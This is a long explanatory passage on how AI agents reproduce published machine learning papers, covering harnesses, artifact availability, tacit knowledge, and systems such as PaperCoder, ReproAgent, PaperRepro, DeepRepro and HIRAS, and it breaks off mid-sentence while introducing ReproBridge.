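# Turning published AI research into working code with AI agents

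## What turning a paper into working code involves

A machine learning paper describes a method, an experiment and the results its authors measured, but authors don't always publish the program that produced those results. Turning a paper into working code means obtaining or writing that program, running it, and checking whether its results are consistent with the published ones. The general term for this is reproduction. Researchers have long done it by hand, to test a claim before building on it or to compare a new method with an older one. In the past few years they have begun to use AI agents for it.

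An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command until it stops or its budget runs out. A program called a harness gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and budget.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, using a deliberately minimal harness. The model has a command line, tools for writing and editing files, a checklist for its plan, a tool that fetches web pages by URL, and a tool that runs a command on a graphics processor. It has up to 300 rounds and a computing allowance fixed in advance, measured in hours on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. When the session record grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces older outputs with a note of where the full text is saved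 on disk. At the end, the agent must fill in a report on what it ran, what it measured and whether it judges the result to have been reproduced.

Artifacts are what authors release besides the paper: code, data, trained weights (the numbers a model has learned) and files that record which software versions to install. Salunkhe and colleagues count an artifact as available only if an agent can reach it with a tool call. A dataset behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request counts as missing.

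The amount of work depends on what was released with the paper. Rerunning a paper means running the released code with the released weights. Retraining means using the released code to train the model again, which is necessary when the weights weren't released. Reimplementing means writing the code from the paper alone.

### One result, three starting points

*SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to adapt CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP can classify an image by scoring it against a short phrase for each class ("a photo of a" plus the class name) and choosing the class with the highest score. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes of land use, CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder classifies 47.60% of images correctly this way. Prompt tuning improves on that by adjusting the numbers that represent the opening words,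 leaving CLIP itself unchanged. It usually finds the adjustment by backpropagation, which works backwards through the model and is not possible on many small devices. SharpZO needs only forward passes, and with a few labelled images per class it reaches 79.42% on the EuroSAT test set.

Salunkhe and colleagues made that figure a pinned result, which is a published number fixed, along with its setting and tolerance, before any agent starts. The setting is CLIP ViT-B/16 with 16 labelled examples per class. Where authors state no tolerance, the agent's number must be within 5% of the published one in relative terms, which for 79.42% means between about 75.4% and 83.4%.

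The method has two stages, and both adjust a vector w of 512 numbers. The first stage is an evolutionary search, in which the program draws 40 candidate vectors from a normal distribution, measures CLIP's error L on the training images with each, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. Yang and colleagues also displace the draws by a step ε* = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖, with ρ = 0.1. This small step in the direction in which the error rises fastest steers the search towards regions where the error also stays low nearby. Without backpropagation, the program has to estimate the gradient ∇L by nudging each number up and down by a small amount μ and dividing the difference in error by 2μ. One estimate therefore takes 1,024 measurements of the error.

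Stage two starts once accuracy on held-out images has gone ten steps without improving by more than 0.01. The program then shifts many numbers at once along a random direction u and uses the slope (L(w + μu) − L(w − μu)) / 2μ to guide each step, which requires two measurements of L. A mask excludes half of the 512 numbers from the shift, and the program recomputes the mask every 200 steps.

SharpZO's code, data and weights are all available. Its repository contains the training script, EuroSAT is a public download, and the code fetches CLIP's weights automatically. The agent has to install compatible software, download the images, find the right settings, run the script and read off the test accuracy. The harness gives the agent the target value but not the configuration, so the agent must work out from the paper that EuroSAT needs a step size of 0.4 in stage one, while some other datasets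 need 0.1 or 1.0.

The task needs little computation. SharpZO took 12.7 minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to reach an accuracy on EuroSAT that all the competing methods could also reach. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated from this that the whole task would take 0.07 H100-hours. That is probably too low, because the 12.7 minutes covers only the time to reach the shared accuracy, which can be no higher than the competitor BlackVIP's final accuracy of 73.10%. The agent is allowed eight H100-hours, so the underestimate does not matter.

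Researchers usually publish their training code but not the trained model's weights. The agent must then prepare the training data, train its own model to completion and evaluate it. Even if the agent follows the same procedure, chance and hardware differences will make its model's accuracy slightly different from the original's.

SharpZO shows that rerunning and retraining can overlap. The released weights that Salunkhe and colleagues counted are CLIP's. The 512 tuned numbers are the product of the experiment, and the agent produces them itself, so even this rerun includes a short training run. If CLIP's weights were private, this would be a full retraining case. The agent would first have to train its own image and text encoders, which would take far more compute, and any shortfall in its copy of CLIP would lower the final accuracy.

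If Yang and colleagues had published no code, CLIP and EuroSAT would still be public, but the agent would have to write the prompt generator, the evolutionary search, both ways of estimating the gradient, the mask, the switch between stages and the evaluation. The paper provides a lot to work from, including pseudocode and a table of settings for each of 11 datasets, but it leaves gaps. It calls its setting "few-shot" without saying how many examples that means, and the figure of 16 comes from Salunkhe and colleagues. The formula for the mask gives each number a score, but the program needs a yes or a no, so the reader has to infer that a pruning ratio of 0.5 means dropping the lower-scoring half. An agent fills such gaps from earlier papers, from convention or by guessing.

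Even a number inside the tolerance would not prove that the agent had rebuilt the method correctly. Yang and colleagues tested altered versions of SharpZO. With a cruder mask, based only on the size of each number, accuracy was between 76.12% and 78.07%. With ρ cut to a hundredth of its proper value, it was 77.74%. All of these results would pass, while those of the rival methods BlackVIP and ZIP, at 73.10% and 74.19%, would fail. Checking against the pinned result can therefore rule out these competitors, but not a version of SharpZO with a part missing. So fidelity, the closeness of the rebuilt code to the paper, has to be specified as fidelity in method or in measured performance.

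### How often each case occurs

Salunkhe and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and had a language model look for each paper's artifacts. The model could fully verify 687 of them.

| Case | What the authors released | Share of the 687 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Code, data and weights | 33% |
| Retrain | Code and data, no weights | 44% |
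| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | 13% |
| Blocked | Necessary data out of reach | 5% |
| Not empirical | No experiment to reproduce | 5% |

By this count, about 77% of the papers came with code, and the most common gap was missing weights. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gave a much lower earlier figure for the share of papers with published code, an average of 19.5% across ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024.

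The two figures probably differ mainly because the counters looked in different places. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the 19.5% covers papers that link to a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub in their abstract on arXiv, where most of the field posts its preprints. This count misses links in the body of the paper and code that authors upload only as a supplement to their submission. It would miss SharpZO, for example, whose link is in a footnote on the first page. Salunkhe and colleagues used a model to read the full text and the supplements.

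The two surveys also cover different years and conferences. In the newer one, people checked the model's verdicts for only a pool of 200 papers, and the 313 papers it could not fully verify may have fewer artifacts than the rest. Even if none of those 313 had released code, though, the share in the whole sample would be about 53%, still far above 19.5%. The 19.5% better reflects how often authors advertise code in the abstract than how often they release it.

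Only a minority of papers therefore need reimplementing, at least at a large academic conference, but they take the most compute. Salunkhe and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 papers from the survey, and estimate that the pinned experiments need 143 H100-hours in total for the 34 rerun papers, 381 for the 33 retraining papers and 630 for the 33 without code. They chose the papers partly by how much compute they needed, so these totals don't represent the conference as a whole. All four agents they tested succeeded least often on the papers without code.

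### The human record

Before agents, much of the evidence on working from the paper alone came from Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher who had spent years writing published algorithms from scratch for his own software library. In 2019 he reported that he had attempted 255 papers without using the authors' code and reproduced 162 of them, or 63.5%. He counted a paper as reproduced if more than three quarters of its experiments supported the authors' conclusion.

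Raff also wrote to 50 authors with questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of author who replies, but it is large enough to suggest that the missing piece was often something the author knew and had not written down. The overall rate depends as much on Raff as on the papers. For example, he could not reproduce any of the Bayesian papers he tried, but he did not conclude that Bayesian research is irreproducible.

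Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, compared how often they could reproduce papers with and without code. They picked 30 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, excluded eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the rest. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven studies with both code and data (86%) and five of the 15 with data only (33%). The samples are small, but the difference is still hard to attribute to chance.

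Gundersen and colleagues list lack of time as a cause for seven of the ten data-only papers they could not reproduce. They might have reproduced some of those papers with a second or third week of work. Few people would spend that long on someone else's experiment, but an agent can do the extra work cheaply.

### The stages of the work

An agent that starts from the paper alone passes through five stages, and released code shortens the middle ones.

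1. **Read.** The agent goes through the paper, its appendices and any released files to find the method and the experiment behind the claim.
2. **Specify.** It turns the prose and formulas into a plan for a program, with a list of files, the order in which they depend on one another and a value for every setting; PaperCoder, the system that Seo and colleagues built, does this in separate planning and analysis steps before it writes any code.
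3. **Write.** It produces the code file by file or, where the authors released theirs, adapts it to the machine at hand.
4. **Run.** It installs the software, fetches the data, launches the experiment and repairs whatever breaks.
5. **Compare.** It sets its own measurement beside the pinned result and judges whether the difference lies within the tolerance.

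## Extracting the method and filling in what the paper leaves out

Authors write papers to explain an idea to other researchers and convince them that it works, but a programmer needs a list of files, the inputs and outputs of each part, and a value for every setting. An agent that works these out from the paper faces two problems. It can lose details that are in the paper, because they are spread over formulas, tables and appendices and the agent's session is long. Other details were never in the paper. This second problem, underspecification, is harder because careful reading can't solve it.

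Even reading a paper is not trivial, because most papers are PDFs and simple text extraction often garbles formulas and tables. *AUTOREPRODUCE* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first converts the PDF with a dedicated tool and then has a model write three summaries: one of the whole paper, one of the method with its formulas, and one of the experimental settings. A judge (a language model that grades a reproduction) gave the resulting code an average of 69.4 points, compared with 58.4 without the conversion tool. Also giving the model the paper's diagrams made little difference. PaperCoder works from text alone, so it misses anything shown only in a figure.

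### From prose to a plan

PaperCoder divides the specification into five steps, four for planning and one for analysis. Each step is a separate request to a language model, and its output is passed to the next step.

| Step | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Overall plan | The paper | A roadmap of the model's components, training objective, data processing and evaluation |
| Architecture design | The paper and the roadmap | A list of files, a class diagram and a sequence diagram |
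| Logic design | All of the above | The order in which to write the files, the logic of each one, and the software packages they need |
| Configuration | All of the above | One file with the settings, such as learning rate and batch size |
| Analysis (once per file) | The paper and the complete plan | A detailed specification of that file: its purpose, inputs, outputs, dependencies and algorithms |

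The class diagram lists the program's components and the data and functions each one holds. The sequence diagram shows the order in which the components call one another. For SharpZO, the prompt-tuning method, the roadmap would name the evolutionary search and the stage that follows it, and the configuration file would hold numbers such as ρ = 0.1 and the 40 candidates per round. The coding step then receives all of this and the paper.

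To find out what each step contributes, Seo and colleagues added the steps one at a time on papers from the ICML conference and had a judge compare the code with the authors' own, on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper alone gave 3.28, and the roadmap raised this to 3.40. Adding the architecture design then lowered it to 3.13, worse than no planning. The model now had a list of files but no order to write them in, and in one case its main program duplicated functions from the data-loading file. Logic design supplies that order, and adding it raised the score to 3.60. The configuration file and the analysis added only 0.06 each, small compared with the spread of about half a point between papers. But the analysis added 0.28 when the judge saw only the paper and not the authors' code.

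Most of the measured gain therefore comes from organising a program with many files. Planning can't supply a value that the authors left out. Such gaps should show up in the configuration file. Seo and colleagues had a judge rate the five outputs separately on 30 papers, and the configuration file scored lowest, at 2.93, against 4.67 for the roadmap. Asking the model to check and revise its own work raised the configuration file's score to 3.93.

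PaperCoder gives the model conflicting instructions for handling details a paper leaves out. In the planning steps, the model is told to name anything unclear and not to make up details when it writes the configuration file. The analysis step repeats the ban on invented values. The coding instructions also forbid made-up configuration, but they include "ALWAYS SET A DEFAULT VALUE" for any setting. If the paper gives no batch size, the model can leave it out of the configuration file and still write code that falls back on a number. One of the generated programs looks up the batch size and uses 32 if it finds none. This kind of default keeps the program running but hides the missing detail. The planning steps can list questions for clarification, but no later step puts them to anyone.

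Seo and colleagues also checked by hand whether the code for five papers reproduced the published results. Two were Seo's own earlier papers, and vague text caused problems in both. The first described its loss function, ORPO, too briefly. PaperCoder probably implemented it incorrectly, and the model did not train as intended. For the second, the code followed the paper closely, but details were missing and the program generated identical samples. Among a larger set of papers, many errors came from data processing, where authors often say little about file formats and preparation.

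In another test, Seo and colleagues deleted the whole methodology section from 30 papers, and the average score fell from 4.26 to 3.75. They call this a substantial loss, but the score stayed surprisingly high. Either the model can rebuild much of a method from the introduction and experiments, or the judge scores plausible code generously.

### Keeping the paper's requirements in view

As the work goes on, a model can lose track of a plan it wrote only once. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical result as code that runs but isn't faithful to the paper, such as code that replaces the paper's algorithm with a generic training loop or leaves out the metric that matters. The ReproAgent system keeps a set of records, called a contract, from the first reading to the last repair.

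The contract has two parts. One holds the requirements that the paper states, and the other holds evidence from related code for what the paper leaves implicit. A requirement is a single duty that the code must fulfil. Hu and colleagues give the example of a paper that uses elastic weight consolidation, a way of training a model on a new task without losing what it learned before. The paper's formula is

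L_EWC = L_RL + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_RL is the ordinary training loss, θ*ᵢ is a weight of the pre-trained model, and θᵢ is the same weight during the new training. Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was for the old task, so the penalty is greatest for changing important weights. λ sets the penalty's overall strength.

The record for this requirement has an identifier, a one-sentence statement, the quotation that supports it and the quotation's location in the source. It also lists the kind of file the code belongs in and what a reviewer should look for. It splits the requirement into three parts: computing F from the pre-trained model on its own training data, adding the penalty term, and using λ = 10,000 by default.

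Each evidence record lists specific lines in a related repository, the requirement they support, why they match, and whether the model may reuse the code or only follow its structure. The system groups related requirements and their evidence into work packages, and a planning step turns the packages into a contract for each file. The system then freezes the requirements, their package assignments and the attached evidence. Later steps can add helper files or refine local choices, but they can't drop a requirement.

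Every active requirement must meet four conditions:

1. At least one work package owns it.
2. At least one file contract includes it.
3. The finished file comes with a record of which lines carry it out.
4. A reviewer, also a language model, returns a verdict: pass, missing, in the wrong place, or inconsistent with the source.

If a condition fails, the system issues a repair ticket with the requirement, the files to change, the evidence, and the requirements that already passed and must stay intact. When the repair budget runs out, the failure stays in the diagnostics. These checks and repairs cover only the requirements extracted in the first reading. If the model overlooks a sentence then, no requirement exists for it, so none of the four conditions can fail.

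Hu and colleagues measured what each part of the system contributes on PaperBench Code-Dev, a benchmark of 20 papers from ICML 2024. A judge marks the code against a rubric, a weighted tree of small criteria. With Gemini 3 Flash, the full system scored 39.7, compared with 25.6 without the requirements and 21.6 without the evidence. They ran each setting only once per paper, but the full system beat both reduced versions on all 20 papers, which is unlikely to be luck.

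It is less clear why the two parts help. Removing the requirements also removes the review that checks them, so the 14.1-point drop includes the effect of losing that review. But the case studies suggest that the records themselves matter. Without them, the score on a paper about image masks fell from 53.8 to 21.3 because the program, though it still ran, lacked the baselines and variants that the paper names.

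The loss of 18.1 points without outside evidence may not be a good measure of how much papers leave out. For one paper, on adapting models at test time, the score fell from 54.9 with the full contract to 23.8 without outside evidence. But even the full version had no outside code attached to the work package for the paper's central method, so the extra points must have come from other parts of the repository. Hu and colleagues credit better organisation and experiment wiring. For another paper, whose score fell from 50.6 to 13.9, the reduced version did not save the expected model files, training log and settings.

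The evidence record for elastic weight consolidation suggests the same thing. The system recorded full confidence in the match, but the preview shows only a few lines that set up a network layer and nothing about the importance estimate F. Related code seems to help the model build a complete, conventional research repository more than it helps the model find choices the paper leaves unstated.

With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReproAgent scored 73.7. DeepCode, which also draws on related repositories but has no contracts of this kind, scored 73.5 with the same model. Contracts help ReproAgent, but a system can score about as high without them.

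### Looking for unstated practice in cited work

Researchers often leave out details they expect readers to know from earlier papers. AutoReproduce, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, searches the target paper's references for these details, a step they call paper lineage. A research agent picks the three references closest to the target in topic and method, downloads them and summarises each one. If a reference links to a repository, the research agent downloads that too, and a code agent selects the files relevant to the experiment. The system then uses each summary and its code as an example when writing its own program. If a reference has no code, the system uses only the summary.

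This could have helped with the loss function that PaperCoder got wrong. That loss, ORPO, comes from an earlier paper, so an agent that can read the original may still implement it correctly when the target paper describes it only briefly.

The system seems to choose references well. Experts listed five key references for each of 13 target papers, and on average 2.23 of the system's three picks were on their list. The three picks included the expert's first choice for 77% of the papers.

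The effect on the finished code is smaller. Without paper lineage, the judge's score fell from 69.4 to 63.2, and the performance gap (the relative difference between the rebuilt code's results and the official code's) widened from 34.5% to 39.6%. These figures come from one run on each of 13 papers, with a model from 2024, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues also supplied the preprocessing code wherever a paper used its own raw data. That is sensible for testing the method, but it removes from the test one of the details that papers most often leave out.

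Compared with the official code, the agents' versions usually had the right overall architecture but differed in small settings missing from the papers, such as the stride and padding of a convolution (how far a filter moves at each step, and how much blank border surrounds the image). Papers also often left out how the learning rate falls during training.

### Learning the habits of a field

Three references give limited evidence of what everyone in a field does. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further with a system called PaperRepro. They borrow a classification from Harry Collins, who studied how scientists pass on tacit knowledge, which they use but don't write down. They sort each missing decision by the least information needed to settle it.

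| Kind | What settles the decision | How PaperRepro looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | The cited papers and their code | It compares the target with its closest references, part by part |
| Somatic | Running the program and watching what happens | It runs, diagnoses and edits the code in a loop |
| Collective | The code and run records of many similar papers | It reproduces groups of papers and keeps the practices that recur |

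For relational knowledge, PaperRepro first narrows down the references that have public code. Five language-model reviewers rank them by how useful their code would be, and the system favours references with a good average rank on which the reviewers agree. It then sorts each part of the target method into code it can reuse as it stands, code it must adapt, and code it has to write. When two references offer the same part, it favours the more relevant one and gives a small bonus to code that needs no changes. New code made up 28% of the first draft for recommendation papers and 23% for time-series papers, and the rest came from earlier work.

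The somatic step covers decisions that experienced researchers make by feel, such as how to keep a calculation numerically stable. PaperRepro runs the draft, reads the errors, logs and results, and edits the code until its results are close enough to the published ones or the budget runs out.

To build PaperRepro's collective knowledge, Li and colleagues collected 191 training papers from recommendation, time-series analysis and graph learning, and grouped them by similar implementation. The system reproduced every paper in a group. It recorded a practice only if it appeared in at least half of those papers and improved results on separate validation papers. The system went through the training papers three times. For one group, the first round produced basic engineering rules, such as keeping all data on the same device, the second added training tricks, and the third added broader lessons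 about model design. Given a new paper, PaperRepro looks up the notes from the three most closely related groups.

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 further papers, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model for every system. PaperRepro had an average performance gap of 10.0%, compared with 34.7% for AutoReproduce (the best earlier system), 53.3% for DeepCode and 57.9% for PaperCoder. It did best on long-term forecasting, with a gap of 3.3%, and worst on detecting anomalies in time series, with a gap of 25.4%.

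They then removed one part at a time. Each row gives the average gap, so lower is better.

| Version | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PaperRepro | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without the part-by-part comparison with references | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without the notes on common practice | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without the run-and-repair loop | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| AutoReproduce, for comparison | 33.2% | 36.5% |

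Without its notes on common practice, PaperRepro was slightly worse than AutoReproduce, so its lead depends on having worked through many similar papers first. That is possible in a heavily studied field such as time-series forecasting, but few similar papers exist for one that opens a new line of research. The notes seem to capture something about the field and not just one model's habits, since notes from a smaller model also helped larger ones.

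There is reason to doubt that the system recovered 90% of what was missing. The run-and-repair loop receives the reference results and keeps editing until the gap between them and its own results is small. That gap is also the main measure of success, so the system can score well with the wrong settings. Human ratings offer some reassurance. Experts gave PaperRepro's code an average of 8.5 out of 10 for method, settings and completeness, compared with 6.2 for AutoReproduce's.

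Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from late 2025, may also have seen some of the test papers or their code in training. Li and colleagues say that all 40 papers came out "after 2025", but nearly all carry dates from 2025 itself, and at least three had appeared as preprints in 2024. If the model had seen them, part of the result comes from remembering code. All the systems used the same model, so this affects the 10% figure more than the ranking. The list of papers also includes two tasks that have no figures in the results table, and it omits two graph-learning tasks that the table includes.

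### One description, four missing details

To see where each system would look, suppose a paper on forecasting electricity demand says: "We multiply the output of each layer by a learned gate g. We train with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and use early stopping. The mean squared error on the test set is 0.162."

A reader would understand the idea, but a programmer would have at least four questions. What is g before training starts? With g = 1 the model begins as an ordinary forecaster, while with g = 0 each layer begins by passing nothing on. Is 0.162 from one run, or an average over several runs or forecast lengths? Which parts of the data are for training, validation and testing? And after how many rounds without improvement does training stop?

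| Missing detail | PaperCoder | AutoReproduce | ReproAgent | PaperRepro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value of g | The rest of the paper, then a default | Three cited papers and their code | Related code attached to the model's work package | The closest cited code, then trial runs |
| Averaging | Table captions and appendix, then a default | Evaluation scripts in the cited code | Related code attached to the evaluation package | Notes on how similar papers report results |
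| Data split | The rest of the paper, then a default | Data loaders in the cited code | Related data loaders and settings files | Cited code, then notes on common practice |
| Stopping rule | The rest of the paper, then a default | Training scripts in the cited code | Related training scripts | Cited code, trial runs and notes |

The data split is probably the easiest to find. Forecasting papers often share datasets and loading code, so the split may appear as a few numbers in any of the related repositories. The stopping rule should be there too, though it may be set to wait three rounds in one repository and ten in another. PaperRepro has an advantage here because its notes could show which setting is more common.

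Averaging is harder to detect from the code, because authors may run the program five times and calculate the mean in a spreadsheet. An agent that reads only the training scripts would then compare its single run with the authors' average and see a difference that has nothing to do with the method.

The gate is new, so no earlier repository contains it. PaperCoder, AutoReproduce and ReproAgent would all have to pick a value, but ReproAgent lists the choices the model inferred for each file, so a careful user could find the guess. PaperRepro could run the program with different values. Suppose g = 1 gives an error of 0.165 and g = 0.5 gives 0.163. Both are within 5% of the published figure, so the agent couldn't tell which value, if either, the authors used.

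### What no system can recover

Li and colleagues make the limit easy to state, although their own definition leaves it out. Let Φ be the set of all decisions needed to rebuild a paper's code. Let R₀ be the paper alone, and let R₃ be everything PaperRepro can draw on: the paper, the cited work and its code, the feedback from its own runs, and the records from similar papers. Write R ⊢ φ if the agent can correctly settle decision φ with the information R. They define the paper's tacit knowledge as

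K = {φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}

These are the decisions that the paper doesn't settle but the full set of resources does. By this definition all tacit knowledge is recoverable. The decisions that remain are

{φ ∈ Φ : R₃ ⊬ φ}

and no amount of searching or retrying with the same resources will settle them. The starting value of g belongs here. So would a set of faulty sensor readings that the authors deleted by hand, or an unusual random split that they never saved. A better model can shrink this set by drawing more from the same evidence, but it can't deduce an arbitrary choice that left no trace.

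A guess is good enough when the choice barely affects the result, but otherwise the remaining source is the author. Edward Raff, who reproduced papers by hand, succeeded far more often when the authors answered his questions. None of these four systems includes a step for writing to authors.

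## Writing, running and repairing the code

The agent has to turn the specification, including any guesses in it, into files that fit together and then get them to run on a particular machine. Current systems are much better at writing the code than at getting it to run.

### Writing the files in order

PaperCoder writes one file at a time, in the order set by its logic design step. If the training script imports the data loader, the model writes the data loader first. Seo and colleagues express each step as

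cᵢ = LLM(R, P, fᵢ, aᵢ, {c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁})

Here R is the paper, P is the plan, fᵢ is the file to write, aᵢ is the detailed analysis of that file, and c₁ to cᵢ₋₁ are the finished files. Because the model's input includes the finished files, it can call an earlier function by its actual name even if the plan gave it a different name.

The repositories have about seven files on average, compared with 28 in the authors' own, and need few changes to run. Seo and colleagues debugged the code for five papers by hand and had to change only 0.81% of the lines, for example to replace an outdated function call or correct a data type. This figure understates the problem, because a single wrong line can stop a program. On ten papers from the full version of PaperBench, which also grades whether the code runs and whether the results match, PaperCoder scored 28.5% with automatic debugging, compared with 11.2%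 for the better of two simpler agents.

Writing files in order works only as long as the plan is right, because PaperCoder writes each file once and doesn't revise earlier files when a later one reveals a problem. Suppose its plan for SharpZO, the prompt-tuning method, has the evolutionary search return only the best vector. The main script also needs the recent accuracies, because stage two starts after ten steps without improvement, but the search file is already finished. The model might call a function that doesn't exist, which crashes the program, or write a second version of the search, which may run and give a different result.

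### Planning again after each round

*DeepRepro* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a new plan after every round of writing code. It works in five steps and repeats the last four.

1. **Blueprint.** Three agents read the paper for different things: one takes the figures, another the problem, datasets and results, and another the algorithms, equations and settings. A planning agent merges their notes into a blueprint of the files, their order, the connections between them and the software they need.
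2. **Sub-plan.** An agent looks at the current state of the repository and picks a small group of related files to write or repair. In the more thorough of two modes, it also gives instructions for each file, notes on how the files fit together, and checks that the finished code must pass.
3. **Writing.** Another agent writes the chosen files.
4. **Memory compression.** A memory agent reduces each finished file to a short entry on its purpose, interfaces, dependencies and implementation.
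5. **Repair.** The system collects errors, and the next sub-plan can make the faulty files its targets. A limit on repairs keeps the system from working on the same fault forever.

Song and colleagues write the state at round t as

Sₜ = (B₀, Pₜ, Mₜ, Δₜ)

B₀ is the blueprint, Pₜ lists the finished and remaining files, Mₜ is the compressed memory, and Δₜ holds the errors. The blueprint never changes, but each sub-plan can depart from it. In the SharpZO example, the memory entry would show that the search returns only a vector, and the next sub-plan could include that file again for repair. The loop ends when a sub-plan contains no files.

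The compressed memory saves space, but the agent then relies on the code summary being correct. The repair step checks only for failed tool calls, invalid writes, syntax errors, and problems with dependencies or the repository layout, so it would not catch a wrong learning rate.

Song and colleagues tested DeepRepro on PaperBench Code-Dev, where a judge reads the code without running it. They compared it with DeepCode, another system for turning papers into code, and with two general coding agents, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

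| System | Average score on five papers |
|---|---|
| DeepRepro | 84.2 |
| DeepCode | 82.9 |
| Cursor | 66.5 |
| Codex | 61.0 |

The five papers are easier than the rest of the benchmark. DeepRepro averaged 75.1 on all 20 papers, which means about 72 on the other 15. Its scores ranged from 41.9 to 94.5. On three papers that machine learning PhD students and graduates had also attempted, it scored 5.4 points above the best of three human attempts.

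DeepRepro's lead over DeepCode is too small to mean much on five papers. Its lead over Codex is large, but detailed sub-plans explain little of it. In the faster mode, where the sub-plan only names the next files, DeepRepro still scored 82.1, which is 21 points above Codex. Those 21 points must come from the blueprint, the memory, the loop or the underlying model. Song and colleagues ran DeepRepro on GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, but they describe Cursor and Codex only as products, so those may have used different models.

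Sub-plans help more when a weaker model writes the code. The thorough mode raised the score by 3.6 points, from 77.6 to 81.2, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the code, and by 2.2 points when GPT-5.4 did. The thorough mode costs about $12.50 per paper and takes an hour and a half, compared with $10 and an hour for the faster mode.

Code from related repositories added less than 0.1 points here, although it made a large difference to ReproAgent. The two results don't contradict each other, because ReproAgent's test used a different model and all 20 papers. They suggest that a strong model needs fewer examples to write a conventional repository.

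### Managers that send work back

*HIRAS* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds supervisors to deal with early mistakes. It keeps PaperCoder's division of the work but gives each step to its own agent, and adds an agent that runs the code. All the agents share a folder. A planning manager supervises the four planning agents, and a global manager supervises the planning manager and the agents for analysis, coding and execution.

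A manager calls another agent with a written instruction. That agent works for a limited number of steps and returns a report. The manager then opens the files and, if something is missing or wrong, calls the agent again with corrections. For example, if the execution agent reports a failed import, the global manager can send the error to the coding agent.

For a paper on approximating a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one, the planning manager rejected the first plan as too thin and asked for steps for each experiment. The new plan specified details that PaperCoder's plan lacked, such as a five-layer encoder and decoder for the image experiment. But the manager had also wasted effort by asking for milestone dates, staff roles and a risk assessment, which are no use to a program. HIRAS scored 66.6% on this paper and PaperCoder scored 33.8%.

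HIRAS scored 64.1% on all of Code-Dev with Claude Sonnet, compared with the 51.1% Seo and colleagues reported for PaperCoder. To separate the managers' contribution from that of the other changes, Hong and colleagues built the system up in stages with two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o mini was the judge for all the scores in this table.

| Version | Code only, Qwen3 | Code only, DeepSeek | Full PaperBench, Qwen3 | Full PaperBench, DeepSeek |
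|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCoder | 26.2 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Separate agents | 29.9 | 37.9 | 15.1 | 18.7 |
| With several attempts per agent | 31.8 | 39.6 | 18.2 | 19.5 |
| With managers (HIRAS) | 34.3 | 43.1 | 19.1 | 21.5 |

The managers raise the score by 2.5 to 3.5 points when the judge only reads the code, but by only 0.9 to 2.0 points when the code also has to run and produce results. They also use more time and tokens. Supervision seems to make the repository more complete but does little to fix the problems that stop it from running.

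Only three of 110 attempts with DeepSeek-V3.1 failed to produce a structured repository. Most failures came later, often because one file imported another incorrectly. For a paper on guiding language models to stay on topic, HIRAS scored 69.7% on the code alone but 11.3% on the full benchmark, largely because the main program could not import its own components. Other attempts failed while installing software or downloading models and datasets.

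### Getting the environment right

A program's environment is everything else it needs to run: the right version of the programming language, the packages it imports, the drivers for the graphics processor, and the data. A package is reusable code written by someone else, and it may need particular versions of other packages. Installing a package to fix one error can therefore cause another.

Authors often leave this information out. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies of published research code. In one, only 25% of files in the statistical language R ran on the first attempt. In the other, more than 90% of Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with text and results, did not document the packages they needed.

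An agent can install everything without an error message and still have an environment that doesn't work. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) measures this with a series of checks on research repositories.

| Check | Share of repositories that passed |
|---|---|
| A minimal run works on an ordinary processor | 51.7–58.6% |
| The installed software matches CUDA | 79.5–93.2% |
| The program runs on one graphics processor | 41.9–48.8% |
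| The program runs on several graphics processors | 34.4–37.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the checks apply to different sets of repositories, but a visible graphics processor is clearly a poor predictor of whether the experiment will run. Many repositories contain their own CUDA code, which the agent has to compile to match the exact version of PyTorch, the most common machine learning framework. Others use two frameworks, and the agent installs only one.

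A container is a sealed copy of a program's environment that can move between machines. Building one successfully is not enough either, because according to *EnvAgent* (2026) it may have the wrong version of a package or lack an optional package that the tests need. The most reliable check is to run the repository's own training or evaluation command.

An agent that repairs an environment command by command can also get one machine working without recording how to set up another. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a harness that avoids this by dividing the installation into blocks and saving a checkpoint after each. When a fix works, the harness adds it to the setup script and reruns the script from a clean start. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, gives agents tested environments, so its scores leave out much of the setup work.

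### Saving a working reproduction for the next agent

Even on a working machine, the agent has to find out which script produces a given number, with which settings, and how the authors combined the outputs. Whoever works this out usually leaves the answers in a chat or command history. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can save them in a form that another agent can use. The system starts with released code, so it helps with rerunning and retraining but not with reimplementing a paper that has no code.

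ReproBridge turns a paper and its repository into a package with four parts:
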